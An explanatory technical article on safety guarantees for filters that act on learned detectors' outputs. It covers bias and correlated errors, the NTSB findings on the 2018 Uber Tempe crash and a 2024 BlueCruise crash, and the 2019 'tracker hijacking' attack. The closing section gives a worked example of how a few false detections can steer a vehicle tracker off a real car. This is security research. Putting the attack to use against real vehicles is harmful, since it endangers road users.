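# Safety guarantees for systems that act on a learned detector's outputs with unknown error

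## How a filter uses a detector's outputs, and what its guarantees assume

A learned detector is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns raw sensor data such as a camera image into a measurement of an obstacle's position, the box around it in the image, or its class (car, pedestrian, cyclist). Self-driving cars, landing aircraft and mobile robots use learned detectors to locate objects. They seldom act on a single output, because the outputs fluctuate from image to image. They pass the outputs to a filter, which combines successive measurements with a motion model to estimate the system's state at each moment, such as its position and speed. A controller then uses that estimate to choose the steering and braking.

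Filters are much older than learned detectors. Rudolf Kalman published the standard one, the Kalman filter, in 1960, and it soon became a critical part of aeronautical and space systems. Its mathematical guarantees about the quality of its estimate assume, roughly, that measurement errors average out to zero, are unrelated to one another and have a known typical size. An engineer can check these conditions reasonably well for a radar or a gyroscope. For a neural network they are mostly false, and its error on an image unlike any in its training set could be almost anything. Researchers working on safety guarantees for these systems study what they can still prove about a vehicle when its detector's error is unknown or only partly known.

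### From image to brakes

A car can use a camera to estimate its distance to an obstacle ahead. Ten times a second, the camera takes an image and the detector draws a box around the obstacle. Distant things look smaller, so the height of the box gives a distance. The filter combines this distance with a prediction from earlier images, and the controller brakes when the resulting estimate, minus a safety margin, is close to the stopping distance. Braking changes the distance and therefore the next image the detector receives. This cycle is called the closed loop.

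Two equations describe the example. The state at image number $k$ is $x_k=(d_k,s_k)$, where $d_k$ is the true distance and $s_k$ the speed at which the gap closes. The motion model is

$$x_{k+1}=Fx_k+w_k,\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\Delta t\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between images. In words: the new distance is the old one minus speed times time, and the speed stays the same. The process noise $w_k$ stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as an unexpected manoeuvre of the vehicle ahead, and the matrix $Q$ holds its variances. (The car's own braking, which is known, would enter as one more term.) The measurement equation is

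$$z_k=Hx_k+v_k,\qquad H=(1\;\;0).$$

Here $z_k$ is the distance that the detector reports, $H$ picks the distance out of the state, and $v_k$ is the detector error, the difference between the reported and true distances, with variance $R$. Real trackers use the same two equations with more entries. For example, the tracker in *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues, 2020), which won a public tracking contest in 2019, describes each road user by eleven numbers, seven of which a laser-based detector measures.

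The Kalman filter alternates between two steps. In the predict step it carries the last estimate $\hat x_k$ and its covariance matrix $P_k$ forward through the motion model:

$$\hat x^-_{k+1}=F\hat x_k,\qquad P^-_{k+1}=FP_kF^\top+Q.$$

The diagonal of $P$ holds the variances that the filter reports for its own estimation errors. They grow in this step, since $Q$ comes on top. The update step starts from the innovation $y$, the difference between the new measurement and what the filter predicted it would be (the time index is dropped from here on):

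$$y=z-H\hat x^-,\qquad S=HP^-H^\top+R,\qquad K=P^-H^\top S^{-1},$$
$$\hat x=\hat x^-+Ky,\qquad P=(I-KH)P^-.$$

$S$ is the variance that the innovation should have. The gain $K$ determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It moves almost all the way if $R$ is small compared with the predicted variance, and hardly at all if $R$ is large. $I$ is the identity matrix. The recursion for $P$ contains no measured values, which is important for safety. The reported uncertainty depends only on $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$, so it is the same after a long run of bad measurements as after an equally long run of good ones.

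The only routine check on the measurements is the gate, a rule that rejects a measurement whose innovation is too large. The size of the innovation is usually measured by the distance $\sqrt{y^\top S^{-1}y}$, which for a single number is the absolute value of the innovation divided by its predicted standard deviation. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, sets the threshold so that 95% of correct measurements should pass. When several objects are in view, the filter also uses this distance to match detections to objects.

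### What the filter guarantees

*Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (Uhlmann and Julier, 2022) gives the conditions for the filter's guarantees. The motion and measurement models must be linear. The process noise and measurement errors must have mean zero, be independent from one step to the next, and have finite, known variances. The starting estimate must meet the same conditions. $P$ then equals the filter's mean squared error, which *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) explains is the smallest of any linear unbiased estimator. A nonlinear estimator may have a smaller error unless the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve).

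The mean-square guarantee does not require Gaussian noise. Many texts, including the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), list it as a requirement, which Uhlmann and Julier call a misconception. They also allow upper bounds in place of known variances, in which case $P$ becomes an upper bound on the mean squared error. This helps when working with a neural network, since nobody knows its error variance exactly.

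A safety engineer usually wants to know the chance that the estimate is off by more than a metre. As Uhlmann and Julier point out, the mean-square guarantee does not provide this. Without assumptions about the shape of the error distribution, the best general tool is Chebyshev's inequality, by which an error exceeds three standard deviations at most one time in nine. With Gaussian errors, the figure is about one in 370. A car that keeps a margin of three reported standard deviations therefore relies on the errors being Gaussian, even though the optimality theorem does not require it.

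### How detector errors depart from the conditions

The most obvious departure from these assumptions is a constant bias. Küppers measured the bias of two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on road scenes and everyday photographs. On road scenes, Faster R-CNN's box centres had a horizontal bias of 0.17 pixels, against a typical error of 7.6 pixels. The worst case was RetinaNet on the photographs, where box heights had a bias of 5.2 pixels, against a typical error of 35. Küppers reasonably judges these biases too small to matter for studying predicted uncertainty, but they matter more to a filter, because averaging over frames shrinks the random error and leaves the bias unchanged. In the RetinaNet case, averaging about 45 independent frames would reduce the random error to the size of the bias.

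Detector error also depends on the state, partly because of geometry. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the obstacle is 1.5 m tall, the box is 50 pixels high at 30 m, and a one-pixel error shifts the distance estimate by about 0.6 m. At 60 m, the same error shifts it by about 2.4 m. The rest of the dependence has to be estimated from data. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on a thousand recorded street scenes and fitted a statistical model to its errors. They divided the car's surroundings into cells of 30 degrees by 10 metres, with four levels of occlusion, and gave each cell its own mean error, variances and detection rate. A single $R$ with mean zero approximates such a map only crudely. *Feature Tracks are not Zero-Mean Gaussian* (2023) reports a similar dependence without a neural network,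 in a classical image tracker whose error variance rises with the car's speed. In a closed loop, the controller's choices change the state and so determine which errors come next.

The assumed error distribution also has the wrong shape. *UCMCTrack* (2023), a tracker for objects in video, treats detector errors as independent and Gaussian. Küppers plotted the box errors of Faster R-CNN on the photographs and found that a Gaussian fitted them poorly. A Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, fitted better. A true Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so the Kalman guarantee would not be defined for it. Errors inside a finite image do have a finite variance, but rare, very large errors can dominate it.

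Successive frames look alike, so a detector that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next in the same direction. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, a study of camera-guided runway landing, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) note that the filter's assumption of uncorrelated errors typically fails for computer vision at high frame rates. They suggest either using only measurements far enough apart in time or using a version of the filter built for correlated noise. Engineers can also introduce correlation by feeding one filter's output into another, because that output is correlated over time and the second filter cannot treat it as raw data. Chance (2024) addresses this problem for networks of sensors in *Adaptive Temporal Decorrelation of State Estimates*. In the safety analysis of *The missing link* (2021), rain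 or snow shifts the detected position of an oncoming vehicle in frame after frame, the speed estimate is wrong as a result, and the car turns left into the vehicle's path.

The equation $z_k=Hx_k+v_k$ does not account for missed detections or for measurements that correspond to no real object. When a detection is missing, the filter skips the update and relies on its prediction alone. *Beyond Kalman Filters* (2024) observes that the filter's errors then accumulate rapidly over several frames, especially for objects that do not move in straight lines. Misses tend to come in runs. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how often and for how long the detector missed it. More frequent detection prevented more collisions up to a rate of about 75%. Beyond that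 it made no difference, and the length of the gaps mattered much more. This result does not hold in every scene. When a pedestrian was crossing the road, frequent losses of the track were dangerous because the software could no longer work out the pedestrian's speed.

All these properties can change when conditions do. Distribution shift occurs when the detector is used in conditions, such as fog, low sun or another city, that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. After a shift, engineers can no longer rely on the numbers they measured beforehand. An attacker can also cause errors deliberately and shape them to pass the gate.

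Two simulation studies by Piazzoni's group suggest that the structure of a detector's errors matters, not just their size. In the 2020 study, independent zero-mean noise of up to 12% of the distance had no major effect on whether the car avoided a jaywalking pedestrian. In the 2023 study, with errors fitted to a real camera-only system, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. The camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the laser-based one did, but the positions it reported were the problem. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because their software versions differ and the fitted errors may also have been larger. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on independent zero-mean noise when testing a vehicle.

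### Where the measurement variance comes from

$R$ is the only place where the filter uses knowledge of the detector. According to *Deep LG-Track* (2025), most trackers use a single fixed value for all detections, although detections differ in quality. $R$ is often set by hand, as in UCMCTrack, which multiplies the width and height of the box by a chosen factor. Chiu and colleagues instead estimated $R$ from the training set, as the variance of the difference between detections and true positions. Their tracking score was 41.7 out of 100 with default values and 56.1 with the values estimated from data.

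The recipe has three weaknesses for safety purposes. Variance measures spread around the mean, so it excludes any constant bias. Chiu and colleagues also counted only detections within two metres of a true object, which leaves out misses and gross errors. Finally, a detector usually errs less on its training data than on new data. Küppers describes a slightly different practice, which sets $R$ to the mean squared error on training data. This includes the bias, but including it does not necessarily help, as the example below shows.

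Alternatively, the detector can predict its own variance for every output, as in *UTrack* (2024). For the landing aircraft, Valentin and colleagues convert the predicted uncertainty of each runway corner in the image into uncertainty about the aircraft's position, which gives the filter a new $R$ at every frame. In a test on one approach, this halved the width of the reported uncertainty, and the reported ranges still covered the truth about as often as they should overall. The method depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions. Küppers found that the variances predicted by both detectors were miscalibrated, meaning that they did not match the observed errors. Correcting them raised tracking accuracy only from 36.8 to 37.7%, and a more elaborate correction, which also estimated how errors in position and size are correlated, lowered it to 34.9%.

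*The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) shows that in radar tracking, when other conditions fail, noise variances tuned directly for accuracy work better than the measured ones. Tuning is therefore useful for building a tracker, but the $P$ that a tuned filter reports no longer represents an actual variance, so a safety margin computed from it is no longer meaningful.

### A bias that the filter cannot see

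The uncertainty a filter reports can be badly misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose the car follows another vehicle at roughly the same speed, so that the distance between them changes by a random amount between frames. The state is then just this distance, which follows a random walk with $F=H=1$. Let the process variance be $Q=0.5$ and the measurement variance $R=1$, in square metres. The filter soon reaches a steady state in which the reported variance after each update is 0.5. The predict step raises it to 1, the gain is $1/(1+1)=0.5$, and the update returns it to $0.5\times 1=0.5$. The reported standard deviation is therefore 0.71 m. The innovation has variance $S=2$, so a gate at three standard deviations rejects any measurement whose innovation exceeds $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$ m in magnitude.

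Now the detector starts to report distances 3 m too long. With the geometry above, a box four or five pixels too short at 30 m would be enough. If $b$ is the bias and $e$ the mean estimation error, each update gives

$$e_{\text{new}}=(1-K)\,e_{\text{old}}+Kb,$$

while the mean innovation is $b-e_{\text{old}}$.

| Frame after the bias begins | Mean innovation (m) | Mean estimation error (m) | Reported standard deviation (m) |
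|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.91 | 0.71 |
| later | towards 0 | towards 3 | 0.71 |

The estimate ends up 3 m too long, which is more than four of the standard deviations the filter reports. A controller that keeps a margin of three standard deviations has only 2.1 m, which is too little to cover the error. The mean innovation stays inside the gate and shrinks to zero as the estimate absorbs the bias. Single innovations scatter around their mean, so the gate rejects the first biased measurement about one time in five, but this only delays the outcome because later measurements can still pass. If the bias is there from the first frame and the filter takes its starting estimate from the first detection, as Chiu and colleagues' tracker does, the innovations average zero throughout.

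A larger $R$ does not remove this error, because the mean error tends to $b$ for any gain above zero. If $R$ is set to the mean squared error instead of the variance, then $R=1+3^2=10$, the gain drops to 0.2, and the reported variance rises to 2. The estimate still drifts to 3 m, but more slowly. The bias is now about two reported standard deviations instead of four, so a three-standard-deviation margin would cover it and leave 1.2 m for all other errors.

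A filter can also estimate the bias along with the state. *Pose Tracking with a Foundation Pose Model* (2026), which tracks the position of a person's head, does this by adding constant bias terms to the state vector. This can work when the motion model or a second sensor provides independent information about the true state. It fails in the car example because the measurements contain only the sum of distance and bias, and no algorithm can separate the two without further information.

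### What correlated errors do to accuracy

Correlation between frames causes a similar but milder problem. Suppose the filter is the same and the detector error has no bias and still has variance 1, but its correlation from each frame to the next is 0.9. The true variance of the estimation error is then about 1.05, while the filter still reports 0.5. The innovations have a variance of only 0.91, compared with the 2 that the filter predicts, because the estimate follows the slowly changing detector error. Anyone judging the filter by the size of its innovations would therefore think it was more accurate than it reports.

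Behera and Kenley (2025), in *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking*, simulated the effect of correlated errors on tracking two objects moving in a plane. Each error was $\rho$ times the previous one plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 3 m. A standard tracker built on Kalman filters had a typical position error of about 4 m with almost no correlation, about 9 m at $\rho=0.8$, and more than 12 m at $\rho=0.9$.

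Only part of the threefold rise is due to correlation itself. In this recipe the total noise also grows with $\rho$, from a standard deviation of 3 m to nearly 7 m at $\rho=0.9$. The simulated trackers also appear to have used the textbook remedy of adding the noise to the state, and Behera and Kenley attribute part of the loss to unstable matrix inversion. Their own version, which avoids the inversion, stayed at about 6.3 m. So the threefold rise is best read as an example of what can happen to a standard tracker under persistent errors, and the scalar calculation better isolates the effect of correlation.

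### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers cannot obtain the classical guarantee for most learned detectors, so they have replaced it with others that vary widely in strength.

Under a worst-case guarantee, the system never leaves the safe set, the set of states that meet the safety requirement, as long as the detector error never exceeds a given bound. In the car example, the requirement might be a gap of at least two metres. The guarantee doesn't involve probabilities, and it holds even if the errors are correlated or biased, provided they stay within the bound. To rely on it, somebody has to establish that the bound holds for every image the car could encounter.

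A probabilistic guarantee over a whole run means that, with a probability of at least 99%, for example, nothing goes wrong during the run. This is much stronger than a guarantee of 99% for each frame. If failures are independent, a detector that runs at ten frames a second and stays within its bound in 99.9% of frames has only about a 37% chance of staying within it for 100 seconds.

Other guarantees are probabilistic over the calibration data, the recordings engineers use to derive the error bound. For example, engineers might record 99 runs, note the largest detector error in each, and use the largest of these as the bound. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the probability that its largest error will exceed the bound is at most 1 in 100. The engineers don't need to know the shape of the error distribution or how errors are correlated within a run. But the 1 in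 100 is an average over all the sets of recordings they might have collected, so the probability can be higher for an unlucky set, and the argument no longer applies after a distribution shift.

The weakest kind of guarantee is only that the system did well in tests. In Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations, the car with the laser-based sensor never came within a metre of the jaywalking pedestrian in 500 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Even this bound applies to the real system only if the simulated errors match the real detector's, and Piazzoni and colleagues note that properly checking an error model fitted to real data would require physical tests.

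## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian whose classification kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, as the car, a modified Volvo XC90, approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no fault at any point. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

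*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. It is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their data and assigned each object to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The NTSB describes the classifier's behavior but not its internal workings, though it notes that developers of such systems rely on machine learning.

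The next stage of the software used an object's class to predict where it would go. It combined the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) with a "goal" that depended on its class and location. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as standing still.

### The last six seconds

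The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data. The car was in the right lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
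| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system registers an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
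| 0.02 | – | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg throughout, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan made sense only if she stayed where she was, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

The car slowed slightly in the final seconds, but only to prepare for a right turn at the next intersection. It is unclear from the data whether the planned slowdown at 0.2 seconds before impact began before the operator took over.

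### Why the detections did not add up to a velocity

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind the final report, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. After each change, the path predictor had the object's current position and perhaps a goal, but no record of its movement.

A single lidar position contains no information about sideways speed, which has to come from several positions over time. Suppose each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A velocity computed from two positions $T$ seconds apart then has an error with standard deviation

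$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sqrt2\times0.2}{T}\ \text{m/s}.$$

The error in the speed estimate is 2.8 m/s after a tenth of a second and 0.28 m/s after a full second. Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg covered about 9 m in the 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 m/s. It would therefore be almost impossible to tell from a tenth of a second of history whether she was walking, but a full second would show it clearly. A filter that uses all the positions in between does somewhat better, but it also needs time to collect them, and the system restarted the history each time it reclassified her.

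The change 4.2 seconds before impact probably did the most harm. By then the lidar had tracked her for one second. With the errors assumed above, extrapolating her movement to the moment of impact would have given a position uncertain by about 1.2 m in a lane 4.1 m wide, which was accurate enough to predict a probable conflict. Instead, the class changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software predicted that the vehicle would stay stationary.

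Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations showed a similar danger when software kept losing track of a crossing pedestrian. In Tempe, the software kept detecting the pedestrian, but a rule made it ignore earlier measurements whenever her classification changed. Perfectly accurate positions would not have helped the path predictor while the class kept changing. The filter guarantees in the previous section cover errors in measured quantities such as position, but not a class label that determines whether the software uses past measurements.

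The lost history explains only part of the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the class stayed "bicycle", so the software had up to 1.1 seconds of history, during which Herzberg moved nearly 2 m sideways. The recorded prediction still had her travelling along the left lane. The goal assigned to the class seems to have outweighed her observed movement. Similarly, the software classified her as "other" for a full second starting 5.2 seconds before impact, and it was designed to treat objects in that class as static.

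The NTSB names the missing jaywalking goal as a flaw, alongside the misclassification of Herzberg and the loss of her tracking history. It gives differing explanations of why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not account for. In its later analysis, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it calls identifying objects a challenging task for any such system. The second explanation fits the rest of the design better, because the software could predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity as long as the classification stayed "pedestrian".

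After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep all of an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, this version recognised a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

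The simulation is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough data to avoid the crash, but weaker evidence for the tracking fix. The new version also contained other changes, and because it classified Herzberg correctly, the simulation did not test how well retaining her tracking history would have worked if her classification had kept changing.

### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software responded with what Uber called action suppression, holding back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

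Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the system detected a hazard that didn't exist and might brake or swerve violently. Waiting a second is a reasonable way to deal with brief false alarms, since many of them will disappear in that time. But it delays the response to a real hazard by just as long, and at its speed the car traveled nearly 19 m in a second.

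The delay applied only to emergencies, so a prediction that came too late for an ordinary stop also meant losing another second. At 45 mph the car could stop in about 42 m without exceeding either braking limit, so a correct prediction about 2.2 seconds or more before impact would have allowed an ordinary stop. The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its path predictor took 4.4 seconds to register a collision course, and action suppression then took one more.

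After that second, the software braked only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen an impact.

The car was about 22 m from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63, because Uber's limits at the time made braking force build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s³), it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. These are rough calculations from the recorded speeds, but they suggest that the limit on how quickly braking force could build up mattered as much as the delay.

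The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development. It criticised Uber for combining this with a policy of not braking for an unavoidable crash, because the combination removed layers of protection. Uber later phased out the delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is little evidence of what would happen on the 45 mph roads for which it had introduced the delay.

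### The other causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than the tracking software. It attributed that failure to her phone, which was streaming a television show and visually distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

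The NTSB traced the contributing factors at Uber to an inadequate safety culture. The company had poor procedures for assessing risk, rarely checked the videos of its operators, and did too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, while other companies such as General Motors' Cruise used two. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

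The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its automatic braking, which came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the impact speed fell below 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these numbers are optimistic, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

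The automated system failed to respond in time because of its estimation design, and the other causes explain why nothing else made up for that failure. The NTSB connected the two when it criticised Uber for inadequately managing the foreseeable risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian crossing mid-block and mispredict their path. Uber could foresee this risk, since its own training prepared operators for jaywalkers.

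### A later case: Philadelphia, 2024

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) documents a related failure in production cars. In two crashes in 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

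In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the car was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. Its combined camera and radar data showed a moving vehicle ahead at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, probably a car swerving around the obstruction. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, the data showed "no vehicle", although a camera image from one second before impact shows the stopped car about 30 m away. The system did not register the stationary car until 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic braking did not activate because it required a confidence of 5.

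This case resembles Tempe in how the designers handled false alarms, although nothing in the record indicates that a changing class erased the object's history, as it did in Tempe. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it ignored detected vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and overpasses could look like stopped cars and cause sudden braking. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera-and-radar braking systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to react under such conditions.

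The NTSB again listed the driver first among the causes, citing alcohol impairment and likely phone use, followed by the excessive speed and Ford's failure to restrict it. For the other crash, in San Antonio, it did list the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. The module that should have recorded the detections in that crash saved no data, so investigators could not determine what the sensors had registered.

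## A tracker steered off course by a few false detections

The software in Tempe could not calculate a pedestrian's movement because it kept discarding her earlier positions. Keeping earlier positions is also risky, because a few false ones can give an object a velocity it does not have, and the software goes on using that velocity after the detections are correct again. Since 2019, security researchers have produced this effect deliberately, first in recorded video and later with a printed pattern on a real car.

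### One filter for each object

Driving software commonly follows objects using tracking by detection. The detector draws boxes on each frame without using earlier frames. A second program, the tracker, links the boxes over time into tracks, one for each object. Each track has its own Kalman filter, whose state usually holds the box's position and size and how fast they are changing.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes the cycle that many current trackers repeat at every frame. The tracker first predicts where each track's box should now be, assuming constant velocity. It then matches the detector's new boxes to the predicted ones. Finally, it updates the matched tracks, starts new tracks for unmatched boxes, and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

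Trackers most commonly match boxes by overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The tracker chooses the pairing with the highest total overlap and rejects pairs that overlap too little.

Two further rules decide when a track begins and ends. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, took their settings for these rules from earlier work on tracking. At 30 frames a second, an object gets a track only after the detector has found it for 0.2 seconds (6 frames) without a break, and loses that track only after two seconds (60 frames) without a match.

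These rules handle random errors well. A false box that appears once never becomes a track, and if the detector briefly misses an object, the tracker keeps it on its predicted path. To erase an object from the tracker's output, an attacker would have to hide it from the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues say this requires a success rate of more than 98% per frame, which no attack had come near at the time. Even if each frame independently had a 59/60 chance of success, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be only about 36%.

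The protection, much like the filter's own guarantees, depends on errors being brief and unrelated to one another. Errors that are consistent from frame to frame look like motion to the tracker.

### Three displaced boxes

For example, suppose a tracker follows the horizontal position of a car that stays in the same place in the image, with a box 60 pixels wide. The engineers have assumed that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and that the velocity changes randomly by about 1 pixel per frame between consecutive frames. The filter's gains then settle to constant values, so each update moves the position estimate by 0.36 times the innovation and the velocity estimate by 0.08 times the innovation.

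The tracker applies two tests before it accepts a match. The overlap must be at least 0.3, which for two boxes of this width allows a shift of up to 32 pixels. The innovation must also pass a 95% gate, which accepts values up to about 24.5 pixels because the innovation's predicted standard deviation is 12.5 pixels.

Suppose the detector misses the car for three frames and in each frame instead reports a box of the same size, 24 pixels to the right of the track's predicted position. All three boxes pass both tests. Each adds 8.6 pixels to the estimated position and 1.9 pixels per frame to the estimated velocity, while the car's true position stays at 0.

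| Frame | Detector reports (pixels) | Estimated position (pixels) | Estimated velocity (pixels per frame) | Prediction for next frame (pixels) | Overlap of that prediction with the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 10.6 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 23.0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 5.8 | 37.4 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 (correct, but no match) | 37.4 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 0.16 |

In the fourth frame the detector is right again, but the correct box now fails both tests. The tracker treats it as a new object, which gets no track until the detector has found it in six consecutive frames. Meanwhile the old track keeps moving right at 5.8 pixels per frame, or about 5 m/s across the road if the car is 1.8 m wide. The tracker deletes the old track two seconds later, when it is more than six car widths away.

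The filter alone would have recovered quickly. If the tracker had accepted the correct boxes in frames 4 and 5, the estimated velocity would have dropped from 5.8 to 0.6 pixels per frame. The matching rule makes the brief error last. As in the earlier example of a constant bias, the filter's reported uncertainty does not reflect the error. After the third false box, the reported standard deviations are still 6 pixels for position and 2 pixels per frame for velocity, while the actual errors are about five and three times as large, respectively.

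A tight enough bound on the detector's error would rule out this attack, which needs errors of 24 to 47 pixels in the example. If the detector never missed the car and never placed it more than 9 pixels from its true position, every box would pass both tests, whatever order the errors came in.

False detections also pull the tracker further off course when it assumes a smaller measurement error. With an assumed standard deviation of 1 pixel instead of 10, the gains rise to 0.75 for position and 0.5 for velocity. A single box 30 pixels off then produces a velocity estimate of 15 pixels per frame and a prediction 37.5 pixels from the car, so the tracker loses the car after one false frame. A gate set for such small errors would reject that box, but a tracker that matches by overlap alone has no such gate.

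Small detection errors can distort velocity estimates even without an attacker. Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Observation-Centric SORT*, calculate that objects in a standard set of pedestrian videos move by an average of only 1.9 pixels horizontally per frame. An error of one pixel can therefore change the estimated speed by a large fraction of its true value. When a track is matched again after a gap, their tracker, OC-SORT, corrects the accumulated drift by filling in a path between the last matched box and the new one and rerunning the filter along it. This should help after an ordinary gap, but it is unlikely to recover a hijacked track, because the real object no longer matches the track and the last box that did match was false.

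### The 2019 experiment

Jia and colleagues called the attack tracker hijacking and described two dangerous uses. In the first, a parked car seems to pull out in front of the attacked car, which brakes hard and may be hit from behind. In the second, the car ahead seems to move aside. The real car then has no track for 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers about 2 m.

They chose 20 suitable clips by hand from 100 random ones in a public collection of driving videos, half for each use. The detector was YOLOv3, a fast and popular model from 2018, and they altered the recorded frames digitally. An attack counted as successful if, once it stopped, the object's box no longer matched any existing track. This took two to three attacked frames on average. With three frames, the success rate was nearly 100%. An attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the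 time unless it lasted until the tracker deleted the track. The shorter hiding attacks that succeeded did so because the camera car turned while the object was hidden, so the object reappeared away from its predicted path.

The near-100% figure applies when the detector has produced the intended false output in all three frames. It is therefore good evidence that the tracker is vulnerable, but much weaker evidence of how easily someone could exploit that vulnerability.

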